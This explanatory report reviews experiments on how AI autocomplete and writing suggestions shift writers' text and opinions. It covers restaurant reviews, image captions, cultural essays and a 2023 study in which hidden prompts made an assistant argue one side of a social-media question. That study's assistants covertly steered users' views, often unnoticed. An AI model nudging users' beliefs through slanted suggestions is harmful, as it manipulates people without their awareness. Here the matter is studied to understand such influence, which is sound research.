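# How small, optional AI writing suggestions change what authors write and believe

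## What writing suggestions are, how they are limited, and how their influence is measured

Autocomplete and AI co-writing tools suggest short pieces of text as a person writes. These suggestions are usually inline, meaning that a word, phrase or sentence appears at the cursor, normally in grey, and enters the draft only if the writer accepts it. Email programs, word processors and phone keyboards all offer them. The suggested text comes from a language model, a program that predicts likely text from the text before it.

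AI writing suggestions began as a way to save keystrokes. Older systems typically offered the next one to three words, and designers mostly avoided longer suggestions because reading and choosing take time (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, *Reactive Writers*, 2026). *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes the purpose of Google's email feature as reducing repetitive typing. Larger language models can also suggest opinions, for example by completing the sentence "The main problem with social media is". Researchers have since asked whether these optional suggestions change what people write and believe.

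Estimates of how many people use these tools depend a good deal on the question asked. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, a report for the polling firm Gallup, found that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. Writing and editing was the most common use, reported by 51% of those users, or roughly one US worker in four. A year earlier, YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) found that 60% of US adults never used AI tools to help them write and only 12% did so at least weekly. Both surveys probably miss some autocomplete, since a person who presses Tab to finish a greeting may not think of it as using AI. Gmail has 3 billion users, according to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, and offers writing suggestions by default to those with its "smart features" switched on.

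### One suggestion, from the pause to the edit

When a writer types "I think social media" and pauses for 750 milliseconds, the assistant that Maurice Jakesch and colleagues built for *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) sends a request to a server, where a language model produces a continuation. The continuation starts to appear about a second and a half after the writer stopped. It appears letter by letter, with small random delays, as if somebody were typing it, and continues until it is at least two sentences long. The writer can press Tab to accept one word at a time, or another key to get a different suggestion.

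Commercial tools work in much the same way. In Google Docs, the writer accepts a suggestion with Tab, the right-arrow key or, on a phone, a swipe. Google's *Use Smart Compose and Smart Reply* lists no key for rejecting one; the writer just keeps typing. By then the writer has usually read at least part of the suggestion. The timing of suggestions also matters, because writers often pause to work out what to say next.

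Once a writer accepts a suggestion, the grey words become ordinary text that the writer can reword, move or delete. Most editors no longer distinguish them from words the writer typed, so researchers use logs to track them. The platform that Bhat and colleagues used records keystroke timing, cursor movements, each suggestion shown and the writer's response to it. Researchers can use such a log to estimate the AI share of text, which is the fraction of words in the final draft that came from accepted suggestions.

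### The limits a designer can set

A bounded suggestion is one the designer has deliberately restricted. *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants* (2024), a review of 115 papers, sorts designers' choices into five categories: task, user, technology, interaction and ecosystem. Most restrictions in use fall under interaction, because they govern how the suggested text appears and what the writer can do with it.

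The most obvious restriction is length. A tool may offer only a word, a phrase or a sentence at a time. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) limits each suggestion to one sentence of at most 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A cap like this limits how much of the tool's text can enter at once, but not the total, since a writer can accept thirty short suggestions in a row. It also does very little to limit meaning. For example, a one-word suggestion after "The council's plan is" could be "overdue" or "reckless".

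A designer can also make the tool show suggestions only when the writer presses a button. This is the only restriction that lets writers finish a thought before reading the tool's version of it, but they have to remember that the help is there. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes a compromise. When the writer pauses, only a small floating tag appears. Clicking the tag opens the suggestion, and the tag fades if the writer keeps typing.

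Writers can sometimes accept a suggestion in parts. Copilot, a coding assistant, lets programmers accept only the next word or line of a grey suggestion, according to GitHub's documentation. Having to decide on each part should make thoughtless acceptance a little less common. This limits what goes into the draft, but the writer still sees the whole suggestion.

AI suggestions are usually marked in grey, which separates them from the writer's own text but disappears once the writer accepts them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future text editors could keep a lasting mark in the margin, or a running percentage of AI text. Even a lasting mark would record only where the words came from, so it would not show when a writer reads a suggestion, ignores it and then makes the same point in other words.

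Nearly every tool lets writers edit its suggestions. Google describes a reply drafted by Gmail as "leaving you free to refine it before giving it your approval", and some editing programs have a button that undoes an accepted change.

Another kind of limit concerns content directly. The tool may change how a sentence reads but not what it claims. Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026) describes a feature roughly of this type, which proposes changes to conciseness, sentence structure, word choice, spelling and grammar. A designer can build a tool that performs only a fixed set of corrections, or can instruct a general language model to make only limited changes. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used the second approach, asking models for minimal edits or for grammar fixes that leave the content alone. An instruction doesn't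 guarantee that the model will comply, so somebody has to check the output. Wording and content can also be harder to separate than they seem. For example, shortening "some researchers doubt this" to "researchers doubt this" makes the sentence more concise but also changes its claim.

### The right to refuse, and four meanings of authorship

These limits rest on the assumption that a writer who can refuse every suggestion remains the author. The reasoning is that nothing enters the draft unless the writer acts, and the writer can undo that act, so the final text contains only what the writer has approved. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed reasoned this way too. They felt in full control because they could, in principle, always change the text.

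The reasoning seems right for a spelling correction. For a suggestion that contains an opinion, it holds only if two further things are true. First, the suggestion must affect the writer only through the text they accept, but a writer who rejects a sentence has still read it and may be influenced by it. Psychologists have long studied a similar effect with numbers, called anchoring, in which a value seen beforehand pulls a later judgement toward it. Second, the writer must already have a view to compare with the suggestion. A writer who paused because they didn't have one yet is poorly placed to notice that the suggestion leans to one side.

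Neither point settles whether a suggestion takes something away from the author. People talk to friends and read newspapers before they write, and nobody thinks this stops them from being authors. The answer depends on what "author" means, and the word can mean at least four things.

"Author" can mean the person who typed the words. The AI share of text measures authorship in this sense, but it is too low when a writer copies out a suggestion by hand and too high when a writer accepts a word they were about to type anyway.

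"Author" can mean the person whose ideas the text contains. Researchers can't tell directly from a log whose ideas those are, so they compare the topics and stance of assisted texts with those of texts that people wrote without help. Stance is the position a text takes on a question, as judged by readers or a classifier. Researchers measure the slant of the suggestions in the same way, as how far they lean toward one side or topic compared with what unassisted writers produce. Because these comparisons are between groups, they can show that assisted writers raise a topic more often, but hardly ever that a particular writer would have left it out without the suggestions.

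Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is "mine", regardless of who holds the copyright. Zhang and colleagues measure it as the average of four questionnaire items on a seven-point scale, covering personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. The feeling does not always match the text's actual origin. According to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, the feature by default fits its suggestions to the way the user normally writes. An idea phrased in the user's own style may be harder to recognise as somebody else's.

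Last, authorship can mean that the writer formed the opinion in the text freely. This sense is the hardest to measure. Researchers can survey the writer's attitude, meaning the position the writer reports holding, usually after the task. But a change of attitude doesn't prove that the writer was less free, since good arguments also change minds. It would be more worrying if attitudes depended on which assistant people happened to get, so that the same people would have reached the opposite position with the opposite tool. Even then, it matters whether they noticed the slant and knew who had set it, as readers of a campaign leaflet normally do.

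A person can be the author of a text in one of these senses but not another. A manager who dictates a letter supplies all of its ideas without typing any of it. A student might type every word of an essay whose argument came from a suggestion the student had just rejected. A limit on suggestions can therefore protect one kind of authorship without protecting another. For example, a length cap may well reduce the share of words that come from the tool, but it protects the writer's opinion only if opinions shift less when writers accept fewer suggested words, which only experiments can establish.

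### Measuring influence: an invented example

Imagine that 200 people each write a short piece on whether their town should close its main street to cars. Experimenters randomly assign 100 of them to a control group, which writes in a plain editor without the suggestions being tested. The other 100 use an opinionated assistant, which is a writing assistant that the experimenters have set up to favour one side of a question, in this case closing the street.

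Researchers assign the assistant at random because people who choose AI tools for themselves may differ from people who don't. They might be younger, busier, or less sure of what they think. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across the two groups, including those nobody measured, so a gap larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the assistant. For the same reason, the analysis has to keep everyone in their original group, even those who ignored every suggestion. If researchers instead compared people who accepted many suggestions with people who accepted few, they would partly be comparing people who already agreed with the suggestions with people who didn't.

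| Invented result | Control group | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Writers | 100 | 100 |
| Texts that argue for closing the street | 40 | 60 |
| Average support afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation of support | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The second row of figures shows stance, which is a yes-or-no outcome here. Researchers often report an odds ratio for such outcomes. The odds are the number of texts that argue for closing divided by the number that don't. They are 60/40, or 1.5, with the assistant and 40/60, or about 0.67, in the control group. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25, where 1 would mean no difference.

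Here, an odds ratio of 2.25 means 1.5 times as many texts, not 2.25 times as many. The gap between the two figures grows when the outcome is common. For example, a rise from 80 texts out of 100 to 90 also has an odds ratio of 2.25, but the number of texts increases by only an eighth. An odds ratio therefore means little without the share in the control group.

Support on the seven-point scale calls for the effect size d, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around their average:

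d = (4.5 − 4.0) / 1.5 ≈ 0.33

The division lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.33 puts the average assisted writer above about 63% of the control group. By a common rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't measure importance, and d doesn't show how the shift was spread across people. An average shift of half a point could mean that everybody moved by half a point or that one person in six moved by three points.

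Chance also makes these estimates uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for this d runs from about 0.05 to 0.61, so the true effect could be close to zero or fairly large. The odds ratio is just as imprecise, with an interval from about 1.3 to 4.0.

The choice of control group changes what the measured effect means. Comparing a slanted assistant with a plain editor combines the effect of having an assistant with the effect of its slant. To isolate the slant, researchers need to compare it with a second assistant that is neutral or slanted the other way. Two opposed assistants produce a bigger gap than a slanted and a neutral one, because each shifts its users in the opposite direction. If the two shifts are equal, an effect size of d = 0.33 between the groups means that each assistant moved its users by half that amount.

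## Ordinary predictive text: restaurant reviews, picture captions and essays about culture

A phone keyboard suggests words that were common in the text its software learned from. That text can lean to one side, so the suggestions can too, even though the keyboard isn't designed to persuade. Experiments since 2018 have found that people who write with such suggestions tend to lean the same way.

### Restaurant reviews

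Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, first checked whether an ordinary predictive text system would have an unintended slant. Online reviews are mostly favourable. In their data, the average rating was 3.6 stars out of 5 for Yelp restaurant reviews and 4.2 for Amazon product reviews. A system trained on such reviews will suggest praise more often than complaints, so the researchers trained theirs on equal numbers of reviews at each star rating.

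Balancing the star ratings didn't remove the suggestions' positive slant. The researchers took reviews that the system had not seen, cut them off partway, and showed crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) a phrase the system would have suggested next to the five words the reviewer had written. At the start of a sentence, the workers judged the suggested phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. The slant was weaker in mid-sentence, and single-word suggestions showed no clear slant. The researchers weren't sure why balancing hadn't worked. One possible reason is that even one-star reviews contain friendly phrases, for example when the writer explains that a friend recommended the place.

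They then tested whether a slant of this kind affects writers. Thirty-eight people each wrote four restaurant reviews on their own phones, two about above-average experiences and two about below-average ones. The keyboard showed three short phrases at a time, and each tap entered one more word of a phrase. The researchers made the keyboard favour positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two. They swapped in a phrase only if it was at least about a third as likely as the one it replaced, so that the suggestions still made sense. They called the suggestions "shortcuts" so that participants would see them as a way to save time rather than as advice.

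Crowd workers scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with the positive suggestions and 0.98 with the negative ones. That gap is about three-quarters of what the researchers would expect if the writer had given the restaurant one more star. The effect size is roughly d = 0.37, but the reviews covered both good and bad restaurants, which widens the spread of scores and makes d smaller.

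The amount of negative content barely differed, probably because even the "negative" keyboard's suggestions were slightly positive on average. The experiment therefore compared strongly positive suggestions with slightly positive ones. It also had no group writing without suggestions, so it can't show whether the positive keyboard raised the tone, the negative one lowered it, or both.

Participants rated each restaurant again after writing about it. Their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with the positive suggestions and by 0.10 with the negative ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the text changed without a clear change of opinion, although 38 participants could have been too few to detect a small one. Participants also made more favourable comments about the keyboard with positive suggestions. A few noticed a mismatch between the suggestions and what they wanted to write,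 and one felt that the predictions "were guiding my writing".

### Picture captions

Two years later, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, added the missing comparison with unassisted writing. They also stopped manipulating the tone, so the keyboard offered the three most likely words. They asked 109 people to write specific, accurate captions for 12 photographs each. Each person wrote four captions with constant suggestions, four with none, and four with suggestions only when the language model's confidence was high enough. The researchers set that threshold so that suggestions appeared about half the time. The model was trained on other picture captions but had no access to the photographs.

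The researchers called a word predictable if the model would have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. This test applied equally to typed words and accepted suggestions, so they could compare captions written with and without suggestions.

| Average per caption | No suggestions | Only when confident | Constant suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable words | 6.69 | 5.83 | 5.55 |
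| Predictable words | 7.93 | 7.53 | 8.31 |
| All words | 14.62 | 13.36 | 13.86 |

Captions written with constant suggestions had about 1.1 fewer unpredictable words (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 1.6), or a sixth of the total. These are quite likely to be the words that matter most in a caption, because a model that can't see the picture has trouble guessing details specific to it. An analysis that the researchers devised after seeing the data supports this. It found that these captions had about 0.3 fewer adjectives each, and that nearly half of the missing adjectives were colours.

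The researchers suggest two ways this might happen. A writer may replace an unusual word with a suggested one, such as "hitter" with "man", or may skip a word altogether. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" may see the suggestion "tennis", tap it, and never type "green". In 69% of the captions written without suggestions, the researchers found at least one place where the keyboard's suggestions would have let the writer skip a word in this way.

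Saving effort doesn't fully explain the result. Suggestions make words easier to enter, so people who only wanted to minimise tapping should have written their shortest captions when they had to type every letter, but those captions were the longest.

The confident keyboard showed suggestions far less often, but this didn't help much. People still used about 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than they did without suggestions, and the data don't show whether this reduction differs from the one with constant suggestions. The length of suggestions may matter more than their frequency. In a dissertation that brings these experiments together, Arnold (2020) reports that phrase suggestions made writing even more predictable than single-word suggestions did.

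Suggestions also had benefits. Most participants typed faster with them. A third of the captions were written without suggestions, and these made up 59% of the captions with uncorrected typos. The 109 participants each voted for the keyboard that had helped them most with accuracy, with specificity and with speed. Of the 327 votes, 206 went to constant suggestions and 20 to no suggestions, so at most 20 participants thought that typing without suggestions had best helped them to be specific.

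These results come from single-sentence descriptions and a model trained for that task. An ordinary phone keyboard predicts less well, so its effect could be smaller.

### Personal introductions

Suggestions can also affect what people choose to write about. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website, with an assistant that offered ways to finish their sentences. The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, each on sentences about one topic (hobbies, work or hospitality) from Airbnb hosts' profiles, and randomly assigned one version to each participant. They deliberately slanted each assistant towards a topic, but none of the assistants favoured a position on anything.

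The researchers dropped eight participants because the assistant had failed to produce suggestions. The other 192 wrote the following number of words on each topic:

| Average words about | Hobbies assistant | Work assistant | Hospitality assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

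People with the hobbies assistant wrote nearly three times as much about their hobbies as people with the work assistant. The effect on hospitality was weaker, probably because anyone addressing future guests will write about hosting them anyway. The two researchers who sorted the sentences into topics knew which assistant each person had used. This may have influenced how they sorted some ambiguous sentences, but it seems unlikely to account for a threefold difference.

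The gap in writing about hobbies remained at about ten words after the researchers adjusted for the number of suggested words each person had accepted. This suggests that simply reading the suggestions influenced people's choice of topic. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between assistants, because participants decided how much to accept.

Wording alone can also affect a decision. The University of Chicago's *Who Gets Hired, Paid and Liked* describes an experiment in which people evaluated two workers, John and Jennifer, using a writing assistant. They offered Jennifer a lower salary than John when the assistant's suggestions were neutral or stressed warmth. The gap largely disappeared when the suggestions stressed analytical ability and confidence, although nobody had argued for equal pay.

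### Indian and American essays

GPT-4o, a much more capable model that OpenAI released in 2024, has a slant its users are less likely to notice. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive inline suggestions of up to ten words. The others wrote without help.

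Everyone wrote four pieces in English, each at least 50 words long. Three were about their favourite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The tasks follow a model by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared culture to an onion with visible symbols on the outside, then heroes and rituals, and values at the core. The email was meant to bring out values without naming anything obviously Indian or American.

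The instructions to GPT-4o gave the essay topic but not the writer's country. When the researchers added "Give American suggestions" in a preliminary check, the output changed little because the model already defaulted to Western suggestions. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian.

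Participants rejected almost nine in ten of the suggestions they saw, most of them within half a second. AI-written text still made up an average of 53% of the characters in the Indian essays and 42% in the American ones.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans gained more from the suggestions than Indians did, but the completion times don't support this. The average task took Indian participants 278 seconds without suggestions and 180 with them, a saving of 35%. Americans went from 232 seconds to 161, saving about 30%, and the difference between the two savings was well within chance. The researchers base their conclusion on words per second divided by the number of suggestions accepted, which was lower for Indians. Because words per second includes everything typed by hand, people who accept more suggestions will tend to score lower on this measure, however useful each suggestion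 was. Indian participants also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%), but this gap is too small to mean much with 260 tasks in all.

To measure style, the researchers turned each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then scored how alike the Indian and American essays on each topic were, with 1 meaning the same. The average score was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country, so part of the change is a general loss of variety.

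To see which group had moved towards the other, the researchers compared assisted essays from each country with unassisted essays from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writers towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved Americans towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the reported p-values overstate their certainty because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when only 118 people wrote them.

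A second test used a simple classifier that predicted the writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6% of unassisted essays and 83.5% of assisted ones. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60% with assistance. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so their embeddings gave the classifier little information about the writer's country.

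The researchers also compared essays by different people on the same subject. One participant, writing without suggestions about the Hindu festival of Diwali, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, setting off firecrackers over four days, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, who had suggestions, chose Diwali "because of the lights and sweets" and described family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". An unassisted essay on biryani, a spiced rice dish, explained how to cook it with nutmeg in the style of the Malabar region and what to serve beside it, while the assisted essay praised its "rich flavors and spices".

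There is less evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, and none of the 24 without suggestions did. But if the three who chose sushi had been assigned at random, all of them would have been in the group with suggestions about one time in five. Christmas was about equally popular in both groups.

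For public figures, Agarwal and colleagues report that the share of Indian participants who chose an Indian fell from 54% (13 of 24) without AI suggestions to 44% (16 of 36) with them. But their own list of choices has 16 different Indian names for the assisted group, and several people chose the same name (five picked the actor Shah Rukh Khan). Counting people instead of names gives 23 of 36, or 64%, so the share rose, though chance could explain the increase.

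Indian writers seem mostly to have kept their own subjects but written about them more generically. This may be because a writer thinking of Shah Rukh Khan will notice that a suggestion of Sylvester Stallone is wrong, but has no reason to object to "rich flavors" in a description of biryani, since the phrase is accurate.

### Better English or lost content?

Most of the Indian participants were writing in a second language. Their essays might have become more like the American ones simply because the suggestions improved their English, which many of them would presumably welcome.

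Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the suggestions worked mainly by correcting Indian writers' grammar. They used LanguageTool, a program that checks text against more than 6,000 grammar rules, and switched off its spelling rules because those treat Indian names as mistakes. If the explanation were right, errors should have fallen more in the Indian essays. They fell by similar amounts in both countries, and only the American reduction was statistically significant.

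This is good evidence against grammar as the main cause, but somebody can write without errors and still use a narrower vocabulary or less idiomatic phrases than a native speaker. Vocabulary did change. Indian essays written without suggestions repeated words more than American ones (d = 0.41), and this difference vanished when both groups had suggestions. The researchers count this as a loss of Indian style, though an English teacher might well consider it an improvement.

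The emails are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The most common suggestions for that task included stock phrases such as "finds you well". If people in both countries accept the same phrases, their emails will be hard to tell apart whether or not anything cultural has been lost. The researchers instead take the classifier's failure as a sign of deep changes in style, since a request for leave doesn't mention festivals or food that would reveal the writer's country.

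The passages about Diwali and biryani are better evidence of lost content, because a writer's English can improve without the essay losing its mention of a goddess. However, the researchers picked these passages as illustrations and gave no count of such details across all the essays. Some of their other examples suggest the opposite. One assisted essay about Ugadi, a new year festival in southern India, describes prayers, a ritual bath and the dish that the family offers to its deities. The convergence looks real, but how much of it is lost content remains uncertain.

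A later experiment avoided the language problem by having everyone write in their native language. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor, one unaided, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and softened requests, per 100 words. Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers with the direct draft than when writing alone, and Americans used 4.9 more with the apologetic one. Drafts in the style of the participant's own country changed the average by about half a marker or less.

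Better English can't explain why emails written in Japanese became blunter. The shift also isn't always towards Western style, since the Americans' emails moved at least as far in the other direction. But the experiment used complete drafts, which the researchers had chosen for their contrast in style, and participants kept most of the text, so their emails were almost bound to take on that style. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a ten-word suggestion would do. The analysis also left out anyone who hadn't asked for both drafts, which was 3% of the Japanese and 36% of the Americans.

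No exact replication has confirmed or refuted the experiment with Indian and American writers, but other studies have found some of the same results. Sakai and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues (2026) also found that Indians accept more suggestions than Americans. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, describes the controlled studies as partial support for the view that language models make writing more alike. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that research abstracts written since these models arrived carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages. This trend can't separate the effect of small suggestions from that of models rewriting whole abstracts.

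*Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested whether a model built in the writer's own country would help, giving Indian participants suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M, an Indian model. Sarvam-M preserved Indian writing styles no better than GPT-4o. When one participant chose India's Independence Day as a favourite festival, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. When the researchers told the model that it was helping an Indian user, more Indian items appeared in the text, but the deeper slant remained. Similarly, a slant towards praise had remained when Arnold and colleagues balanced their reviews by star rating.

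## An assistant with an opinion on social media: the 2023 experiment with 1,506 writers

Arnold and colleagues asked 38 people to rate restaurants again after reviewing them, and any change of opinion was too small to distinguish from chance. Five years later, Jakesch and colleagues ran the first large test of whether suggestions affect belief. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, they had 1,506 people write about a public issue, two-thirds of them with an assistant that argued for one side. In *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, Cornell University's account of the work, Waldron (2023) describes it as the first study to show that writing with an AI tool can sway a person's opinions.

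### The task and the hidden prompts

Participants saw a page that looked like a Reddit discussion, with a post asking whether social media is good for society. They had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers chose the topic from ProCon.org, a site about controversial issues, because it is political and easy to write about but few people have entrenched views on it. Opinions on it were therefore probably easier to change than opinions on a topic like abortion.

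The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to a control group that wrote without suggestions, 508 to an assistant whose suggestions presented social media as good for society, and 491 to one whose suggestions presented it as bad. All were US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and six in ten leaned liberal.

Both assistants used GPT-3, an OpenAI model far weaker than today's. To give each assistant an opinion, the software added an instruction, hidden from participants, before their text. It told the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In trials with only this instruction, the model's suggestions supported the writer's side when the writer argued strongly against the assigned one. The researchers therefore added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, asking for one sentence that continued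 the essay on the assigned side.

The software requested a suggestion when a writer paused for 750 milliseconds. Writers accepted the text one word at a time by pressing Tab or clicking a button, so accepting a twenty-word sentence took twenty presses or clicks.

To measure stance, the researchers split the posts into 9,223 sentences and had 500 other people judge whether each sentence argued that social media is good, bad, both or neither. Where two judges rated the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. To measure attitude, they asked participants after the task, "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" They separated this question from the writing task to make its purpose less obvious.

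### Effects on the posts and on the survey

| | Assistant in favour | Control group | Assistant against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences arguing that social media is good | 45% | 28% | 18% |
| Sentences arguing that it is bad | 25% | 36% | 53% |
| Survey: yes, good for society | 45% | 35% | 26% |
| Survey: no | 25% | 33% | 41% |

Jakesch and colleagues write that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and that people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are odds ratios. The probability that a sentence took the assistant's side rose by less, from 28% in the control group to 45% with the favourable assistant (about 1.6 times) and from 36% to 53% with the critical one (about 1.5 times). (The paper's text gives 38%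 for critical sentences in the control group, but only the 36% in its chart fits the odds ratio of 2.0.) Waldron goes further and says that people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, although the judges rated sentences.

The confidence interval is about as narrow as if 9,223 people had each written one sentence. Sentences by the same person tend to express similar opinions, so the real uncertainty is larger, though not nearly large enough to put the result in doubt.

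The researchers also scored each post from −1 (every sentence critical) to 1 (every sentence favourable), counting "both" and "neither" sentences as zero. Each assistant moved the average score by about 0.29 from the control group's, an effect size of d = 0.5. The paper calls this effect large, though it is medium by Cohen's rule of thumb. The assistants moved scores in opposite directions, so the gap between them is twice as big, at around d = 1.

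The experiment had no neutral assistant, but comparing the two opposed ones makes up for that. The two shifts were almost equal in size. If merely having an assistant made people more cheerful about technology, the favourable one would have had the bigger effect, so the slant seems to account for nearly all of both shifts.

Attitudes moved less, with an effect on the survey answer of d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. With groups of this size, the confidence intervals run from roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Each shift is equivalent to 17 or 18 people in every 100 moving one step on the scale of "no", neutral and "yes". These effects are small by the usual standard but large for a few minutes with an optional writing aid.

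### How much people accepted, and what they noticed

Most participants did much of the writing themselves. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, used suggestions for part of another 25%, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Use varied widely, however. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten took more than three-quarters of their post from the assistant.

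How much people accepted depended partly on whether they already agreed with the assistant, and so did what they noticed about it:

| | Assistant shared the writer's view | Writer was neutral | Assistant opposed the writer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with no accepted text | 59% | 62% | 72% |
| Sentences accepted whole | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Called the suggestions balanced and reasonable | 80% | 64% | 52% |
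| Disagreed that they were | 10% | 16% | 30% |
| Said the assistant had inspired or changed their argument | 34% | 23% | 20% |

More than half of the people whose view the assistant opposed still called its suggestions balanced and reasonable, and two-thirds said it had knowledge and expertise. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Waldron that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

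The question about balance, however, also asked whether the suggestions were sensible. Someone who found them sensible but one-sided might have agreed, so the true share who missed the slant could be lower. The question about influence has a similar problem, since a writer can be glad of an idea without thinking it changed their argument. But many writers would have had to misread these questions for most of them to have been aware of the slant and its influence.

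### Haste and the wish to please

Participants received $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, however carefully they did it, so they may have accepted suggestions they didn't believe just to finish sooner. The data partly support this. Among people who wrote their post in under 160 seconds, the assistants shifted stance by 0.38, compared with 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. Haste probably added to the effect, but an effect remained among people who had ample time to write five sentences.

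Comparing people by writing time gives weaker evidence than comparing the randomly assigned groups, because an assistant can change how long someone takes. A person who finished in three minutes with suggestions might have needed four without them, so the same time band may contain different kinds of people in each group.

The total time saved is a better guide to whether people used the suggestions out of haste. Bhat and colleagues, who later analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions, found that people with an assistant took 248 to 250 seconds on average, compared with 269 for people without one. They saved only about 7.5% of the time, although roughly 31% of their text came from the assistant. People who cared only about finishing could have saved much more. Haste also doesn't easily explain the survey results, because answering "yes" takes no longer than answering "no".

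The wish to please researchers is harder to dismiss, because it could affect the survey answers directly. Participants who guess what researchers hope to find sometimes give them that answer, which psychologists call a demand effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combines 252 effects from 52 studies and reports that giving participants explicit cues about the hypothesis has an average effect of g = 0.21 (g is similar to d), almost exactly the size of the shift in attitudes.

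Jakesch and colleagues answer that few participants guessed the study's purpose. When asked what it was about, most said people's opinions of social media or their use of writing assistants. Only about 14% mentioned that it might be testing the assistant's effect on opinions. Participants who thought the suggestions were balanced also wouldn't have known which answer would please the researchers.

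Research on demand effects in online studies also makes this explanation less likely. The meta-analysis draws mostly on students who took part in person. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) tested 2,252 people from Prolific, which also supplied the writers in the 2023 experiment. Some participants were told outright what the researchers expected. This changed what they believed about the hypothesis but had no detectable effect on how much money they gave away, how they judged a moral dilemma, or how they felt about a social group. *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which covers five political science designs and over 12,000 participants, likewise argues that online survey experiments are robust to the problem. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence from experimental economics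 in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact is limited.

Woodley and colleagues estimate that demand effects in their tasks typically stay below d = 0.20. An effect of that size couldn't produce the change in the posts. It could in principle produce most of the change in attitudes, but only if people who had to guess the hypothesis responded about as strongly as people could plausibly respond when told it. Demand effects may have contributed a little to the change in attitudes, but they probably don't fully explain it.

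### A strong slant and a missing baseline

Jakesch and colleagues made their assistants strongly one-sided to learn what such a tool could do if someone misused it. Judges rated a sample of the suggestions. Of the suggestions that were complete sentences, 86% took the intended side and 8% were balanced. Of those that finished a sentence the participant had begun, 62% took the intended side.

An ordinary assistant would rarely favor one side this strongly. Without the extra instruction, GPT-3 tended to follow the writer's own argument, and a tool that does this will often reinforce the writer's opinion rather than oppose it. The effect sizes therefore don't estimate how much everyday autocomplete changes people's views about social media.

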